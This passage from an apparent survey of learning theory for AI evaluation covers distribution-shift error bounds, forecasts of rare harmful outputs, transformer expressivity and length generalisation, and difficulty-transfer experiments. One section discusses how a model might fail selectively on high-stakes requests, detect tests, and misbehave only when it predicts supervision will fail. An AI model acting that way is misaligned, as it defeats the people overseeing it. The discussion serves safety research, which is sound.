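$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2m') + \ln(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda.$$

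The divergence $\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures differences between the inputs in the two settings that this class of classifiers can detect. Half the divergence is the largest change, from one setting's sample to the other's, in how often any two classifiers in the class disagree. Measuring it requires no labels, because the classifiers are compared only with each other. The square root term allows for the limited number of inputs. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest total error across the two settings, meaning the sum of the error in each, that any single classifier in the class can achieve.

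To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. As with a surrogate and its target, $R_T(h)$ is at most $R_T(h^*)$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree in the new setting. That rate is at most their disagreement rate in the source setting plus half the true divergence. Whenever they disagree in the source setting, at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most $R_S(h) + R_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, since $R_S(h^*) + R_T(h^*) = \lambda$.

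A tester cannot estimate $\lambda$ without labels from the new setting, because $\lambda$ includes an error rate in that setting. Suppose two people receive the same mix of email, and 30% of it is newsletters. The first person considers newsletters spam and the second does not, but they agree about everything else. A filter that is perfect for the first person is wrong 30% of the time for the second. The divergence is zero, since the emails are the same, and $\lambda$ is 0.3, since any filter must misjudge each newsletter for one of the two people. The whole increase in error therefore appears in $\lambda$, which the tester cannot estimate from unlabelled email. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small $\lambda$ as the relevant case, and for many shifts that is reasonable, but it remains an assumption.

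The bound is also loose. For a class with a VC dimension of 100, and 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each setting, the square-root term alone is about 0.63 at 95% confidence. Neural networks usually have VC dimensions in the millions.

### Bounds based on disagreement

The classic bound has to hold for every classifier, while a user needs a guarantee for only one. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore fix the classifier $h$ and look for the worst plausible version of the truth. They define the disagreement discrepancy $\Delta(h, h')$ as the rate at which $h$ and another classifier $h'$ disagree in the new setting, minus the rate at which they disagree in the source setting. If $y^*$ is the rule that gives the right answers in both settings, then by definition

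$$R_T(h) = R_S(h) + \Delta(h, y^*).$$

The true rule is unknown, so a trained critic takes its place. The critic learns to agree with $h$ on source inputs and to disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the true rule's, the critic's discrepancy can replace the last term, with an added allowance for sampling.

For example, suppose $h$ has an error rate of 5% in the source setting, and the best critic disagrees with it on 2% of source inputs and 20% of new ones. The discrepancy is 18 points, so the estimated limit on its error in the new setting is 23%. With 10,000 inputs from each setting, the allowance at 99% confidence adds 3.4 points to that limit.

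Rosenfeld and Garg used critics that can only draw linear boundaries through the network's internal features or its output scores. They argue that even a simple critic trained to make the classifier look bad should find a larger discrepancy than the true rule does, because the true rule isn't chosen for that purpose. They acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, and that no method can bound the error under an arbitrary shift without some assumption. The proof therefore replaces an unanswerable question with a more concrete one, which has to be tested by experiment.

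On 11 image datasets, 98.9% of the bounds held for ordinary training methods when the critics used the output scores. The guaranteed accuracy differed from the true accuracy by an average of 15 points. Four earlier methods, which estimate accuracy from the model's confidence, were off by only 7 to 11 points, but they overestimated accuracy in 70–88% of cases. This makes them a poor basis for safety decisions, even though their average error is smaller.

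Rosenfeld and Garg also predicted where their method would fail. Domain-adversarial training teaches a network to represent source and new inputs alike, which prevents the critic from distinguishing them. Only 75% of the bounds held for networks trained this way. The method would fail entirely in the newsletter example. Both settings have the same inputs, so every critic has a discrepancy of zero, and the method would guarantee the second person a perfect filter. The assumption that one rule is right in both settings excludes such cases, but unlabelled data cannot confirm that assumption.

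Later researchers have adjusted the critic in opposite directions. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) argues that the critic is too pessimistic about new inputs that closely resemble source inputs, where the classifier should do as well as before. Mishra and Liu trained a second classifier to recognise which setting an input came from, and pushed the critic less to disagree on inputs where this was hard to tell. For ordinary training methods, the average gap between the bound and the true accuracy fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the share of bounds that held also fell, from 98.9% to 93.4%.

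To maximise the discrepancy, a critic should disagree with the classifier on every input that is more common in the new setting than in the source setting. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the loss function Rosenfeld and Garg used does not produce such a critic when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data. With ten classes, for example, the critic starts to disagree only when an input is 1.8 times as common in the new setting. It can therefore miss part of the discrepancy, so a bound that looks tight may be false.

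Marchant and colleagues designed a loss function without this fault. It found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model, and in every case when they altered half of the new images to make the bounds fail. But with the new loss, the bounds still failed more often than they should have at high confidence levels.

These methods bound the errors of classifiers, and Mishra and Liu leave language models to future work. Text poses an additional problem because it may omit a variable that affects the right answer. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a bound on the effect of such variables. For example, two patients might type the same question about a medicine when only one is pregnant. If a new clinic has more pregnant patients, the standard answer's accuracy changes even though the questions look the same.

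The theory is still changing at a basic level. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, found that earlier measures of a change in the right answers fail when the two settings contain different inputs, and they proposed measures that can be estimated from samples. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) covers inputs that have no single right answer, as when experts disagree. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a new standard for judging a learner's error when the training data are labelled and the test data are not, and describes even defining the problem formally as a major difficulty.

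### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Even without any shift, a test can miss failures because it is much smaller than the deployment. Suppose a model passes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

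Having no failures in 1,000 trials is therefore consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day at a million requests a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. If one of the $n$ trials fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about $4.7/n$.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to measure below this limit by getting more information from each query. A language model's answers vary, so a query that produced a safe answer might produce a harmful one on another attempt. They call the chance that a query produces a harmful answer its elicitation probability. Two queries may both produce safe answers in a test, even though one would produce a harmful answer once in a hundred attempts and the other once in a billion.

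Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability reached by only one query in $n$. Jones and colleagues assume that $-\ln Q(n)$ falls as a power of $n$ once $n$ is large. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect this pattern. They fit the curve to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability $Q$ of 0.01%, and the top query in 1,000 has one of 1%. With ten times as many queries, $-\ln Q$ has halved from 9.2 to 4.6. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase, the top query in 10,000 will succeed 10% of the time and the top query in 100,000 about 32% of the time. A developer could predict from 1,000 mostly harmless results that someone will eventually find a query that works about a third of the time.

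The test of the method used 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all seeking instructions for making the substance. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing time, most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text rather than of any harmful answer. The models were two 2024 versions of Anthropic's Claude and their base models.

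The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been wrong by factors of thousands. Of all the forecasts, 34% were too low, which is the dangerous direction. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the results instead of a line to the top ten, were too low 72% of the time.

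Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given elicitation probability were better, off by a factor of about six or seven on average. These were probabilities of a single revealing keyword. In a smaller but more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained such a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

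Many small risks can also add up. If each of 500,000 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 39%. Forecasts of this kind of combined risk from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

The $3/n$ limit is a theorem, but these forecasts depend on the curve keeping its shape beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked this only for deployments up to three orders of magnitude larger than the test, and only with queries from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt their queries to the model. The forecasts also depend on ten results, so another test set could produce quite different forecasts. They are useful as an early warning, but a low forecast does not guarantee that the risk is low.

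### Errors that need not be random

A low failure rate is most reassuring when the chance of failure doesn't depend on what is at stake. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that learning theory usually treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed, but a sufficiently advanced model might control when it fails.

The bounds hold whether or not errors are random. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, requires test items to be drawn at random, but the errors can follow any pattern among them. Someone who concludes from a low failure rate that serious failures must be rare is assuming that errors are random.

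Suppose a model handles a million requests, of which 100 could lead to a disaster. If the model fails at random on 0.1% of requests, the chance that any of the 100 goes wrong is about 10%. A model that detected those requests could fail on all 100 and nowhere else. Its failure rate would be 0.01%, making it ten times more reliable by the usual measure. A random test of 1,000 requests would also have about a 90% chance of missing all the dangerous ones.

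AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* describes a related possibility, in which a system that wants to escape human supervision misbehaves only when it can predict that supervision will fail. Forecasts from elicitation probabilities might not help, because the system could behave well on every other input and leave no gradual trend to extend. If the system can tell a test from real use, the test items no longer represent deployment, and even the bound on the average failure rate covers only its behaviour in tests.

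Testing the dangerous cases separately solves part of the problem. If a model passes 3,000 realistic high-stakes trials without a failure, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on its failure rate in such cases. The tester can then use importance weighting to combine these results with those from ordinary requests. But this works only for dangers that the tester can recognise in advance and reproduce so convincingly that the model does not distinguish the tests from real use.

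For other dangers, someone has to search for inputs that would make the model misbehave, which AISI calls "eliciting bad contexts". It is not known whether a model contains enough information to construct such inputs. A failed search is weak evidence that none exist because, as Jones and colleagues note, it may have been in the wrong place or ended too early. Evidence from the model's internals could help, because the impossibility theorem for circuits applies only to testers who see nothing but the answers. AISI wants to combine mathematical guarantees with behavioural tests, studies of model internals, and evidence that training reaches the state the guarantees assume.

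Developers can also limit how much harm an error can do. AISI's *Learning Theory* lists open problems of this kind, including how to restrict a system's actions in cases a guarantee does not cover, how to check a proposed action before it takes effect, and how to let a system decline when it is unsure. For example, if a person must approve every large payment, a model can lose only small sums at a time, even if it chooses its errors cleverly. The developer then has to show that the approval step works and that many small losses cannot add up to a large one.

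## Proofs graded by task class and input length

The impossibility result for black-box tests assumes very little about the model. If we know more about how a model computes and what a task requires, we can sometimes prove something about inputs of every length. Most such proofs concern transformers, the type of neural network used in nearly all large language models.

A proof that some setting of a transformer's weights solves a task does not show that training will find such a setting, or that a model trained on short inputs will stay correct on long ones. An example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of a's and b's contains an even number of a's. Some setting of the weights solves parity at every length if the model's numbers are precise enough. But transformers have long struggled with parity in experiments, as Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Formal Framework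 for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*.

### Regular languages, context-free languages and TC0

Theorists describe such tasks as languages. A language is a set of strings, and the task is to decide whether a given string belongs to it.

A language is regular if a finite automaton can recognise it. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of internal states. Parity requires two states, "even so far" and "odd so far".

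A context-free language is one generated by a grammar whose rules can nest inside each other. An example is the set of balanced bracket strings, such as (()()). No finite automaton can recognise this set, because brackets can nest to any depth and the automaton would have to track how many are open. Every regular language is also context-free. The two classes are the lowest levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the kind of grammar or machine they require.

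The class TC0 is based on parallel computation. A task is in TC0 if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it at every input length, using a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with that length. Besides ordinary logic gates, these circuits can use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. A single majority gate can decide whether a string has more a's than b's.

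TC0 does not correspond to any level of the Chomsky hierarchy. Suppose someone shuffles five labelled cups, and the task is to say whether they end up in their original order. An automaton with 120 states, one for each arrangement, can do this, so the task is regular. If a widely believed conjecture is true, the task is outside TC0, although the same task with four cups is in TC0.

In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) argue that circuits are a better guide to transformers than the Chomsky hierarchy. A transformer processes its whole input in parallel through a fixed number of layers, whereas an automaton reads its input one symbol at a time.

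### What a transformer can express

In each layer of a transformer, attention computes a weighted average of information from different positions in the text. Circuits with majority gates can compute such averages in a fixed number of layers, so a transformer that answers immediately can solve only the tasks that these circuits can solve, a class called TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal proved this in earlier work and start from it in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). If the standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, no transformer that answers immediately can track five cups through shuffles of every length, or decide for every network of one-way roads whether a route connects two given points.

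The result allows the precision of the model's numbers to grow with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to store a position or a count. With a fixed number of bits, a transformer can do much less. If it pays equal attention to $n$ positions, each gets a weight of $1/n$, which rounds to zero with 8 bits after the binary point once $n$ reaches a few hundred. The model can no longer compare how many a's and b's a long string contains. Earlier research showed that such transformers recognise only a small subclass of the regular languages, according to Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*. The automata for this subclass never return to a state they have left, which rules out parity.

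More layers also help. If the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input length, transformers can express every regular language, including the one for five cups.

### Written intermediate steps

A transformer can also write intermediate text, which researchers call a chain of thought, before it answers. For the five cups, it could write down the new arrangement after every swap. Each step then requires only the previous arrangement and the next swap, however long the shuffle is.

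Merrill and Sabharwal proved how the power of a transformer depends on the number of tokens it writes for an input of length $n$:

| Intermediate tokens | Tasks a transformer can express |
|---|---|
| None | Only tasks in TC0 |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Only tasks solvable with working memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| Proportional to $n$ | All regular languages and some others |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the tasks solvable in polynomial time |

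The positive results come from having a transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. If a Turing machine solves a task in $t$ steps, where $t$ is at least the input length $n$, some transformer can solve it by writing about $t$ tokens. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that writes $t$ tokens in roughly $t^2 + n^2$ steps.

These constructions assume precision that grows with the logarithm of $n + t$. They also assume that attention divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions, that a position cannot attend to itself, and that the network uses a modified form of normalisation (a rescaling of its internal values). The upper limits do not depend on these design assumptions. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a later finite-precision result showing that a chain of thought lets a fixed number of layers solve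 step-by-step problems that would otherwise need many more layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal choose the weights by hand, so their proof does not show that training would find them. The number of steps can also be impractically large. Their method for the road network writes a number of tokens proportional to $n^2$, or on the order of a million for an input of 1,000 tokens.

### When short strings are enough

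For finite automata, the required length of the test strings is known exactly. If two automata with at most $n$ states each agree on all strings of up to $2n-2$ symbols, they agree on every string. With 10 states each, strings of up to 18 symbols are enough.

To prove this, we sort the states of both automata, at most $2n$ in all, into accepting and rejecting groups. We then repeatedly split any group whose members lead to different groups after reading the same next symbol. After $k$ rounds, two states are in the same group exactly when no string of up to $k$ symbols distinguishes them. Once a round splits nothing, no later round can split anything. We start with two groups and can end with at most $2n$, and each round that splits a group adds at least one, so there are at most $2n-2$ such rounds. So if no string of up to $2n-2$ symbols distinguishes the two starting states, no string does.

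Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, state this as a guarantee about learning. A learner that sees the right answer for every string of up to $2n-2$ symbols and picks the smallest automaton that fits those answers will be right on strings of every length.

The guarantee requires a known limit on the number of states. An automaton that accepts only strings of 19 or more symbols gives the same answers as one that rejects everything on all strings of up to 18 symbols, but the first automaton needs 20 states. The learner also has to see every string up to the required length. With two letters, there are 524,287 strings of up to 18 symbols. Automata with 40 states require a length of 78, which means about $6 \times 10^{23}$ strings.

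For context-free grammars, no program can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the grammar. Chen and colleagues proved this even for linear grammars, a restricted type. A sufficient length exists for each size, because only finitely many grammars have that size. But if a program could calculate it, or any larger number, another program could decide whether two grammars generate the same language by comparing them on all strings up to that length. Computer scientists proved decades ago that no program can decide this.

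### C-RASP and length generalisation

Length generalisation means being right on inputs longer than those in the training data. Huang and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind for transformers, using an idealised learner. For each $n$, the learner picks a transformer with a context window of $n$ tokens. The transformer must give the right output on every input of up to $n/2$ tokens and, among those that do, come close to minimising a penalty for layers, precision, large weights and attention between distant positions.

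Suppose a single algorithm solves the task at all lengths and uses positions only in limited ways, such as looking at nearby tokens or at every third token. Then from some $n$ onwards, every transformer in the series is correct on its whole window. This is because the penalty rules out all but finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one that remains eventually makes a mistake on an input short enough to be in the training data.

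Huang and colleagues extended C-RASP, a small programming language, to work out which tasks qualify. The guarantee applies to any task that has a C-RASP program. Such a program can check which symbol is at a position, count the earlier positions that meet a condition, and add, subtract and compare counts. For example, it can recognise balanced brackets by checking that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end.

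C-RASP cannot express parity. A program can count the a's, but it has no way to determine whether an arbitrarily large count is even.

The theory makes a more detailed prediction for copying. If no symbol occurs twice, a transformer can copy a string of any length by repeatedly finding the last symbol it wrote in the original string and writing the symbol that follows it there. When symbols repeat, it may find the wrong occurrence. Huang and colleagues proved that no algorithm of the permitted kind can copy arbitrary strings, because the amount of information that the second half of the input can use from the first grows only with the logarithm of the length. Copying 1,000 random bits requires all 1,000. They used a similar argument to show that no such algorithm can add two numbers of arbitrary length.

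They tested these predictions by training transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols, choosing the training settings using inputs of up to 100, and measuring accuracy on inputs of 101 to 150. On eight algorithmic problems, including copying with and without repeated symbols, success and failure matched the theory. They also tested 17 regular languages, having found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalised only on the 13.

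All of these tasks are in TC0, so circuit complexity could not have predicted which ones would fail. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) therefore describes C-RASP as a finer-grained guide to transformers than earlier measures.

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang and colleagues had earlier trained several types of network on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. They concluded that a task's level in the Chomsky hierarchy helps predict which networks will generalise, and that tasks at the higher levels require a network with an added stack or memory tape.

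Later work showed that the Chomsky hierarchy is a poor guide to how well transformers generalise. They generalise well on balanced brackets, and even on strings of a's, b's and c's in equal blocks, a language that is not context-free. But they fail on parity, which is regular, and on a regular task that looks even simpler, deciding whether the last letter other than "e" in a string of a's, b's and e's is a "b".

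### A larger test of C-RASP

Yang, Veseli and colleagues found an exact method for deciding whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. It distinguishes languages that look almost identical. For example, C-RASP can express the language of strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", but not the language of strings built from "ab" and "aabb".

The reason is easier to see if each "a" is read as a step up and each "b" as a step down. In the first language, every trip below the starting level must reach a depth of two exactly once, and a program can check this by comparing two running counts. In the second, a trip above the starting level may reach a height of two once or not at all. If one trip reaches it twice and another never does, the totals are the same as for two permitted trips that each reach it once.

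In experiments on 125 regular languages, researchers trained small transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Models for languages with C-RASP programs stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths, while models for the other languages typically failed on strings slightly longer than 50 symbols.

These results show what training can achieve at best. For each language, the researchers chose the model size and settings that did best on the longest test strings. They then tried up to 1,000 random starting points until five models were perfect at the training lengths, and the main results show the best of the five. The failures are more convincing because they occurred despite this selection, but the successes are less informative about an ordinary training run.

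### How long the training inputs must be

Huang and colleagues' theorem guarantees that some training length is enough, without specifying it. Chen and colleagues calculated bounds on this length for restricted C-RASP programs. For a one-layer program with whole-number constants no larger than $T$, training strings of length on the order of $T^2$ are enough. For a restricted class of two-layer programs with $K$ counting conditions in the first layer, the bound is $T$ raised to a power proportional to $K$.

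In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) derived upper limits on how long training inputs must be for idealised transformers with one or two layers to generalise to longer inputs. Their proof replaces a long input with a short one that has almost the same effect on the model. For example, if a model responds only to the proportions of different symbols, a string of a million symbols with 30% a's can be replaced by a short string with the same proportions. One part of the one-layer limit grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error quadruples that part. It also grows with the sixth power of the vocabulary size, which makes it enormous for a real language model.

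In the experiments, the error levelled off as test inputs grew longer. The level was lower for models trained on longer inputs and higher for more complex tasks, as the theory predicts.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no program can calculate a sufficient training length for all C-RASP programs, even those with only two layers. The same holds for transformers that do not round numbers inside attention. They showed how to turn any polynomial equation into a C-RASP program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution in non-negative whole numbers. The number of times each letter occurs in the string gives the value of one variable. A program that calculated the training length would make it possible to decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution, which mathematicians have known since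 1970 to be impossible.

If the transformer also rounds numbers inside attention to a fixed precision, a sufficient length can be calculated, but it may grow exponentially with the size of the model. For example, some transformers with 16-bit precision accept a string only if it contains at least 65,536 a's, so on shorter strings they behave exactly like a model that rejects everything.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied how the number of training strings trades off against their length for these fixed-precision transformers. Suppose the learner sees $N$ random strings of up to $K$ symbols from an alphabet of $s$ letters. With high probability, its error rate on strings of any greater maximum length is at most

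$$\frac{s}{s-1}\cdot\frac{B}{N\,a(K)}, \qquad a(K) = \Pr\left(\mathrm{Bin}(K, 1/s) \ge C\right).$$

Here $B$ depends on the sizes of the models and the required confidence, and $\mathrm{Bin}(K,1/s)$ is the number of successes in $K$ trials that each succeed with probability $1/s$. The automaton that compares the trained model with the correct one can change state at most $C$ times. It never returns to an earlier state, so it must eventually settle, and $a(K)$ is a lower bound on the probability that it settles within $K$ symbols.

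With two letters and $C = 10$, $a(K)$ is about 0.001 for strings of 10 symbols and 0.59 for strings of 20. Doubling the length therefore reduces the number of strings required by a factor of about 600. Making the strings even longer helps little, because $a(K)$ cannot exceed 1.

Experiments with ordinary training showed a similar pattern. One task was to determine whether a string contained all 15 letters of an alphabet, and the test strings were five times as long as the training strings. With the same total number of training symbols, fewer but longer strings often gave better results. But Henry and colleagues say they cannot yet calculate realistic training lengths for particular models, because the formulas contain very large constants.

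Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues also point out that experiments have found only partial length generalisation. A transformer may generalise from strings of 50 symbols to strings of 150, or from 40 to 500, but its accuracy eventually falls as the strings get longer. The researchers suggest this may be partly because perfect generalisation requires impractically long training strings.

### Models that reason at length and use tools

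The TC0 theorems describe how a model's abilities are limited as inputs grow without bound. A deployed model has a finite context window, and a large enough network could in principle solve any task within a fixed window. A task outside TC0 is therefore not necessarily impossible at a particular length.

Models that write long chains of thought can also solve problems beyond the limits on immediate answers. But the text they write becomes part of their input, so they may have to generalise to longer reasoning as well as to longer problems. Merrill and Sabharwal's results do not show whether training teaches a model to do this reliably.

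Tools change the task a model has to perform. A model that can run code needs only a short program to solve parity for strings of any practical length. But if it has to copy the string into the program, that copying is one of the tasks C-RASP cannot express. The model can avoid this by having the program read the string from a file.

The link between C-RASP and deployed models is also uncertain because of how those models are trained. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C\*-RASP, whose guarantees again rely on an idealised learner. The experiments mostly used small transformers trained from scratch on a single task, whereas deployed models learn from a huge variety of texts. Huang and colleagues also prove their theorem only for transformers that receive no information about positions or learn a separate code for each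 one, and leave other methods to future work.

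## Experiments that raise difficulty step by step

Researchers have also tested full-sized language models on tasks whose difficulty they control. In an ordinary benchmark, the questions a model fails may differ from those it passes in subject, wording and length as well as difficulty, so the score does not show what caused the failures. Researchers can find where a model starts to fail by changing only the difficulty, and can check whether a right answer depended on luck by rewording the question at the same difficulty.

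### Training at one level and testing at the others

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, trained language models on questions of one difficulty level and tested them on the other levels. They used six public datasets: ARC (school science), GSM8K (school maths word problems), MATH (competition problems), MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), BBH (assorted reasoning tasks) and MuSR (questions about long stories, such as murder mysteries). For each dataset, they used item response theory to estimate every question's difficulty from the answers of more than 4,000 language models, then sorted the questions into ten equal levels. To check the levels, they tested two newer models whose answers had not been used in the estimates, and accuracy fell as the level rose.

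Kordi and colleagues then fine-tuned seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on one difficulty level at a time and compared each with its original version. The gains were largest at neighbouring levels and shrank with distance, and accuracy eventually fell below its starting point in both directions, on easier and harder questions. On MMLU-Pro, training on the easiest tenth helped with other easy questions, but performance dropped quickly in the harder half. On BBH, training on the hardest questions made models worse at easy ones. On ARC, training on any level changed little, and on GSM8K the Qwen models improved moderately across levels while the Llama models mostly did not. The paper shows these changes in a separate heatmap for each model and dataset but does not give an average loss for either direction.

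Some of the levels were very small. A tenth of MuSR is about 76 questions and a tenth of ARC is 117, compared with about 1,200 for MMLU-Pro. Kordi and colleagues left two other datasets out of their main results because models learned little from fewer than 55 questions per level. Weak transfer on MuSR and ARC may therefore partly reflect a lack of training data. The results for MMLU-Pro and BBH are better evidence, and they give a reason to doubt that a model that scores high on a very hard benchmark must also be reliable on easier questions.

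### Why earlier experiments found more transfer

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, had reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They measured accuracy on hard questions without training ($A_0$), after training on easy questions ($A_{\text{easy}}$) and after training on hard ones ($A_{\text{hard}}$), and computed

$$\frac{A_{\text{easy}} - A_0}{A_{\text{hard}} - A_0}.$$

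If training on hard questions raises accuracy from 50% to 60% and training on easy ones raises it from 50% to 58%, the ratio of the easy-training gain to the hard-training gain is 80%. This ratio was usually between 70% and 100% in the experiments, which also included ARC and GSM8K.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The ratio compares the gain from easy training with the gain from hard training, so it can be high even when both gains are small. If hard training adds one point and easy training adds 0.9, the ratio is 90%, but both gains would barely show on a chart. Hase and colleagues also compared only broad groups of easy and hard questions, and noted that transfer may weaken when the gap in difficulty is large enough.

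Kordi and colleagues suggest another reason: most earlier difficulty measures were human ones, such as school grade. A set of questions that is easy for people can contain many that are hard for models, so training on it may cover the whole range of difficulty for models. This cannot be the full explanation, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with a measure based on models' errors. The training methods also differed. Hase and colleagues often put eight or ten worked examples in the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, while Kordi and colleagues adjusted all the weights over five passes through the data, which can damage abilities the model already has.

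Two papers add to the evidence that the training method matters. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen models on 802 easier planning problems, and every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on harder ones. Reinforcement learning worked best. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on easy tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, raised a 7-billion-weight model's score on hard tasks by 60.1 points.

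But reinforcement learning on easy tasks does not always transfer to harder ones. *BuggyMLE* (2026) sets difficulty by the number of bugs inserted into machine-learning code, with 22 test tasks at each level. An agent trained only on easy tasks repaired half of the programs with one bug and none of those with five or ten. An agent trained only on hard tasks repaired 23% of the one-bug programs, while one trained on all levels repaired 73%. The samples are small. By the calculation for tests with no successes, zero out of 22 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 13%.

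Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, found that reinforcement learning on the hardest tenth of examples produced gains of up to 47%, compared with 3–15% for easy ones. Their training method, GRPO, learns from the contrast between good and bad attempts at the same problem. There is no contrast if the model always solves a problem or never does, so "hardest" here has to mean hard but sometimes solved.

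*Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains the mixed results with two error terms:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{train}}\|\pi_{\text{pre}})}{n}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}, \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}).$$

The left-hand term resembles a PAC-Bayes penalty. It grows with the distance between the trained model and the base model and shrinks with the number of examples $n$. The right-hand term, the total variation distance, measures the mismatch between training and test questions, and more examples of the same kind do not reduce it. Harder training data may increase the penalty but reduce the mismatch with a hard test. The best difficulty level is therefore intermediate, and it rises as the base model gets stronger. This explains the direction of the effects but does not predict the best level for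 a particular model.

### Puzzles with adjustable size

A puzzle lets the experimenter set difficulty without relying on anyone's answers. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the shortest solution while the rules stay the same.

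Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, on this and three other puzzles. They collected 25 attempts per model at each size and used a simulator to check every move. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles. Reasoning models were ahead at medium sizes, and beyond a certain size both types scored close to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, was almost perfect with five disks (31 moves) but began to fail at eight (255 moves).

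Two further results made the paper controversial. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although most were well below their output limit. Giving the models the solution algorithm did not improve their accuracy. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning skills that generalise to harder problems.

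The essay *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* objects that researchers should rule out mundane explanations before accepting an ambitious one. An obvious candidate is the accumulation of small errors. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes $L$ moves with probability $p^L$:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% accuracy per move | Success at 99.9% |
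|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% |

A model that follows the right method at every size but makes errors at a constant rate would therefore still show a collapse. Cutting its error rate tenfold would move the collapse by only about three disks. Knowing the algorithm in advance would not help a model whose errors come from carrying it out. However, a constant error rate does not explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error after move 100 with ten disks but before move 50 with 12, whereas a constant rate would put the first error at about the same move on average.

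### Output limits and impossible puzzles

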